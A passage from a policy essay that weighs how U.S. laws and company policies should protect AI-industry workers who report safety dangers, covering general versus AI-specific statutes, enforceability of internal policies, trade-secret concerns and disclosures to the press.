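The Chamber of Commerce and its allies also objected that SB 53 created a special standard for one industry. They wanted no new standard, but their objection also supports giving every worker the right to report a danger, as Illinois has done. Ganz and Koch would accept either an AI bill or an amendment to a general whistleblower law, and they treat New York's general law as the model for which dangers to cover.

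A general law avoids disputes about who counts as an AI worker. It gives the same rights to a safety researcher, a product engineer, and a nurse who sees a hospital's diagnostic software fail. It is also less likely to be preempted.

But Congress has usually protected workers one industry at a time. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, compares AI workers with those in nuclear energy and aviation, who have their own statutes. A federal danger standard covering all workers would affect millions of employers, many of whom would oppose it.

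A general law would also fail to address some features of AI work, such as the use of outside evaluators and payment in equity. A general law with a few additions for AI is the better choice for a state that has no danger standard. In Congress, a law for one industry is easier to pass because a general standard would meet more opposition.

### The case for safety rules first

Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who has represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, warns against relying on whistleblowers to regulate the AI industry. In *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025), she traces this approach to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Colorado protected workers who raised safety concerns because it couldn't write rules fast enough. Colorado legislators later proposed a similar law for AI workers. Alexander testified for the bill, which failed, but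 she fears that legislators will protect whistleblowers instead of regulating the technology.

Her objection is partly about fairness. If the law places no limits on a company, an engineer who speaks up may be the only obstacle to a dangerous release, and has to risk a career to do so. Her objection is also about results. If the model is lawful, an official who receives the engineer's warning may have no power to act on it.

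Transformer unintentionally supports Alexander's worry when it recommends whistleblower protections to AI companies partly because they might help the industry avoid prescriptive regulation. A coalition that supports the AIWPA has a similar fear about Congress. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), the coalition rejected any deal that would trade federal whistleblower protections for a ban on state AI rules.

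Alexander wants both kinds of law, so the dispute is about which should come first. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that protections become more important when governments deregulate, because insiders are then one of the few remaining checks. The Institute for Law & AI similarly treats whistleblower law as a cheap way for a government to gather information for deciding what rules to write.

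Officials can also have more power than expected. The Commerce Department used export-control law to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An engineer's warning might have prompted a similar order. But export controls exist to protect national security, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that harms vulnerable users.

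There is no good reason to delay a whistleblower law until safety rules exist. Waiting would leave workers unprotected for years, and the rules would then depend on the same workers to reveal violations. But Alexander is right that a whistleblower law can't replace the rules, and Ganz and Koch, who wrote a guide to such laws, consider it equally important to have an agency with the power to act.

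### What companies promise in their own policies

A company can protect its staff without any new law, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes a case for this. It argues that colleagues who know the product can often resolve safety questions best, because these questions need a lot of context. The policy also lets staff go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company, and promises not to retaliate against them if they act in good faith.

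On paper, OpenAI's policy covers more than SB 53 does. It applies to everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and to any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society. OpenAI would break its promise if it fired the product engineer in version A for warning a federal agency.

Anthropic's policy is narrower, covering suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic manages catastrophic risks. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor how well the system works, which no other leading AI company had made publicly.

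The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scored nine companies' policies on 29 points. The table shows the five American companies.

| Company | What the public can read | Safety concerns covered | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on one type of report | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Safety concerns described in answers to the institute's survey | 5.6 |
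| OpenAI | A full policy | Any good-faith concern about harm from its technology | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | Rules for catastrophic risks still in development | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Imminent threats to public safety, in a general statement | 1.0 |

Mistral and Alibaba scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. These scores are only a rough guide. Google DeepMind scored higher than OpenAI despite not publishing a policy, because the institute gave credit for survey answers. OpenAI got zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy says staff can use its hotline for this. The institute also gave zero when it had no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy rather than bad treatment of whistleblowers.

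### Who can enforce a company's policy?

Workers usually can't enforce a company's internal policy on raising concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that such a policy creates no enforceable rights unless it says so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies normally employ people at will. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that personnel policies can limit an employer's freedom to fire people, but noted that a signed at-will agreement generally defeats a claim based on those policies.

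Parts of OpenAI's promise also depend on the law. The company treats taking documents outside its computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". An engineer who wants to show an agency her test results therefore needs a statute that protects her, and in version A there may be none.

OpenAI's internal process also has limits. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The company says this is not a formal investigation, and the team may conclude that managers have already considered the issue properly. This is a sensible way to handle most disagreements, but it gives an engineer little help if the senior people who made the decision were wrong.

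AIWI reports that 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021 began with an internal report, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. The figures describe different groups, so they don't measure how much riskier internal reporting is. There is still reason to expect some extra risk, because a manager can't punish someone for a report he doesn't know about.

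A company can also abandon its policy. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is especially vulnerable to such changes, because staff have one less breach to report each time the company removes a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

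Company policies are still worth having. A good internal channel can get a flaw fixed in days, and SB 53 shows how a law can require one. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy didn't commit to several things SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates to the person who made the report, though the company may provide them in practice. The law obliges the company to give those updates to covered employees in California, but employees elsewhere have to rely on its goodwill.

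### Trade secrets and security

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53. Transformer reports that it also came to support SB 1047, while criticizing the bill's whistleblower provisions.

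The Institute for Law & AI supports legislation but takes seriously the concern that it could expose sensitive information. If a law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could learn a rival's secrets by hiring away one employee. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

Legislators can reduce both risks by limiting who may receive a report. The institute suggests protecting only reports to a government office or hotline that can store sensitive information securely. Bullock and Arnold think this would benefit companies, which would know how officials handled their secrets, and workers, who would know that someone qualified was reading their reports.

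However, a worker with only one permitted recipient has no other protected way to report if that office ignores her. The AIWPA would also protect reports to Congress and law enforcement, which means more people could leak a secret but makes it harder for one unresponsive office to block a warning. A law could limit what might leak by protecting a worker only if she reveals no more than her report requires. An engineer can usually explain what a model did without handing over the model.

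### Vague standards and ordinary disagreements

The California trade groups also argued that SB 53's terms were too subjective to apply consistently. Precise thresholds would address that objection, but they would leave workers unprotected when they report dangers outside those thresholds. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that offers excellent advice on carrying out terrorist attacks with conventional explosives. That advice could lead to hundreds of deaths, but SB 53 wouldn't cover it because the law covers expert help only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover Gantt's example of chatbots and psychosis either.

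"Substantial and specific danger" is a looser test, but courts have applied it to federal employees for decades. The company, which can ask its lawyers, also bears more of the uncertainty than an engineer, who would otherwise have to estimate how many people a model might kill.

Employees who dislike a product decision pose a harder problem. OpenAI tells its staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", which is surely right at a company developing new technology. Transformer reports that executives fear whistleblower rules could make their companies unmanageable.

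Requiring a reasonable belief deals with much of this. Ganz and Koch define it as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances, so an engineer who ignores her own test results would not meet the standard. The AIWPA requires a reasonable belief, which is stricter than the good-faith standard Princeton CITP attributes to it.

Two competent engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The law would only prohibit the company from punishing the one who reports a danger, and the company could still release the model.

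The objection is stronger against some additions that advocates want. Ganz and Koch would protect concerns that safety researchers raise as part of their normal duties. They would also copy California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. A researcher whose job is to find dangers might report one every month, so the company would have to overcome that presumption whenever it disciplined her, even for something unrelated. Legislators could keep the protection for routine reports and limit the presumption to concerns that workers formally escalate.

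### Small companies

Transformer reports a concern that AI companies could find it almost impossible to follow rules that differ between states. A startup without a legal department would have the most trouble. But the Institute for Law & AI considers whistleblower laws minimally burdensome, and a ban on retaliation requires no paperwork from a company that doesn't retaliate. Such a company may still have to defend itself against a dismissed employee who sues and loses, and a small firm may struggle to afford that defense.

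Size thresholds can spare small companies the administrative costs. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel only at large frontier developers, and the EU requires an internal channel only at companies with at least 50 workers. A threshold is harder to justify for the ban on retaliation itself. A company with ten employees can adapt a powerful model for a dangerous purpose, and the engineer who objects may be the only person who can warn anyone. The AIWPA avoids this mistake by covering companies of every size, and it does not require them to set up a reporting channel.

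### Should the law protect disclosures to the press?

Supporters of whistleblower legislation disagree most about version D, in which the engineer tells a journalist. The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to tolerate public disclosure once other processes had failed. AIWI published a proposal by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues to write a similar protection into the AIWPA. But a guide by Ganz and Koch, which AIWI published the same year, advises against protecting public disclosure in the United States because such protection would be unprecedented there.

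Legal protection for workers who take safety concerns to the press would not be entirely new. Federal employees already have some protection when they do so. Connecticut also lets private employees sue if an employer punishes them for speech that the First Amendment would protect from the government, unless the speech seriously interferes with their work. Still, no federal law gives private employees a general right to take a safety concern to a journalist, and a bill that created one would probably lose supporters in Congress.

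The best argument for protecting disclosures to the press is that publicity sometimes works when officials don't act, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements. James Ball, who wrote Transformer's article and reported on Edward Snowden's leaks for the Guardian, says that whistleblowers usually come to the media only after trying to raise concerns internally. His experience suggests that protecting disclosures to the press wouldn't make most people skip the other steps, although he hears only from those who eventually contact a journalist.

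On the other side, nobody can take back a disclosure once a newspaper has printed it. An official who receives details of how a model breaks into computers can keep them secret while the company fixes the flaw, but attackers can use the same details at once if a journalist publishes them. An engineer who is angry with her employer may also misjudge which details are safe to reveal.

Protection for going to the press therefore matters more if no authority can act. The engineer would seldom need a journalist if an agency had the staff to assess her warning and the power to stop the release, but no American agency clearly has both. A narrow press protection is therefore reasonable. It would apply only if she had already tried an authority or the danger was imminent, and it would let her describe the danger but not the technical details that would let someone reproduce it.

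OpenAI is already subject to rules in Europe that may protect staff who go to the press. Its policy lists media leaks as misconduct, but an appendix tells staff in EU countries when the law may protect them. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin may therefore have a legal defense for going to a newspaper that a colleague in San Francisco lacks, even if both are warning about the same model. The Future of Life Institute gave the policy 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure.
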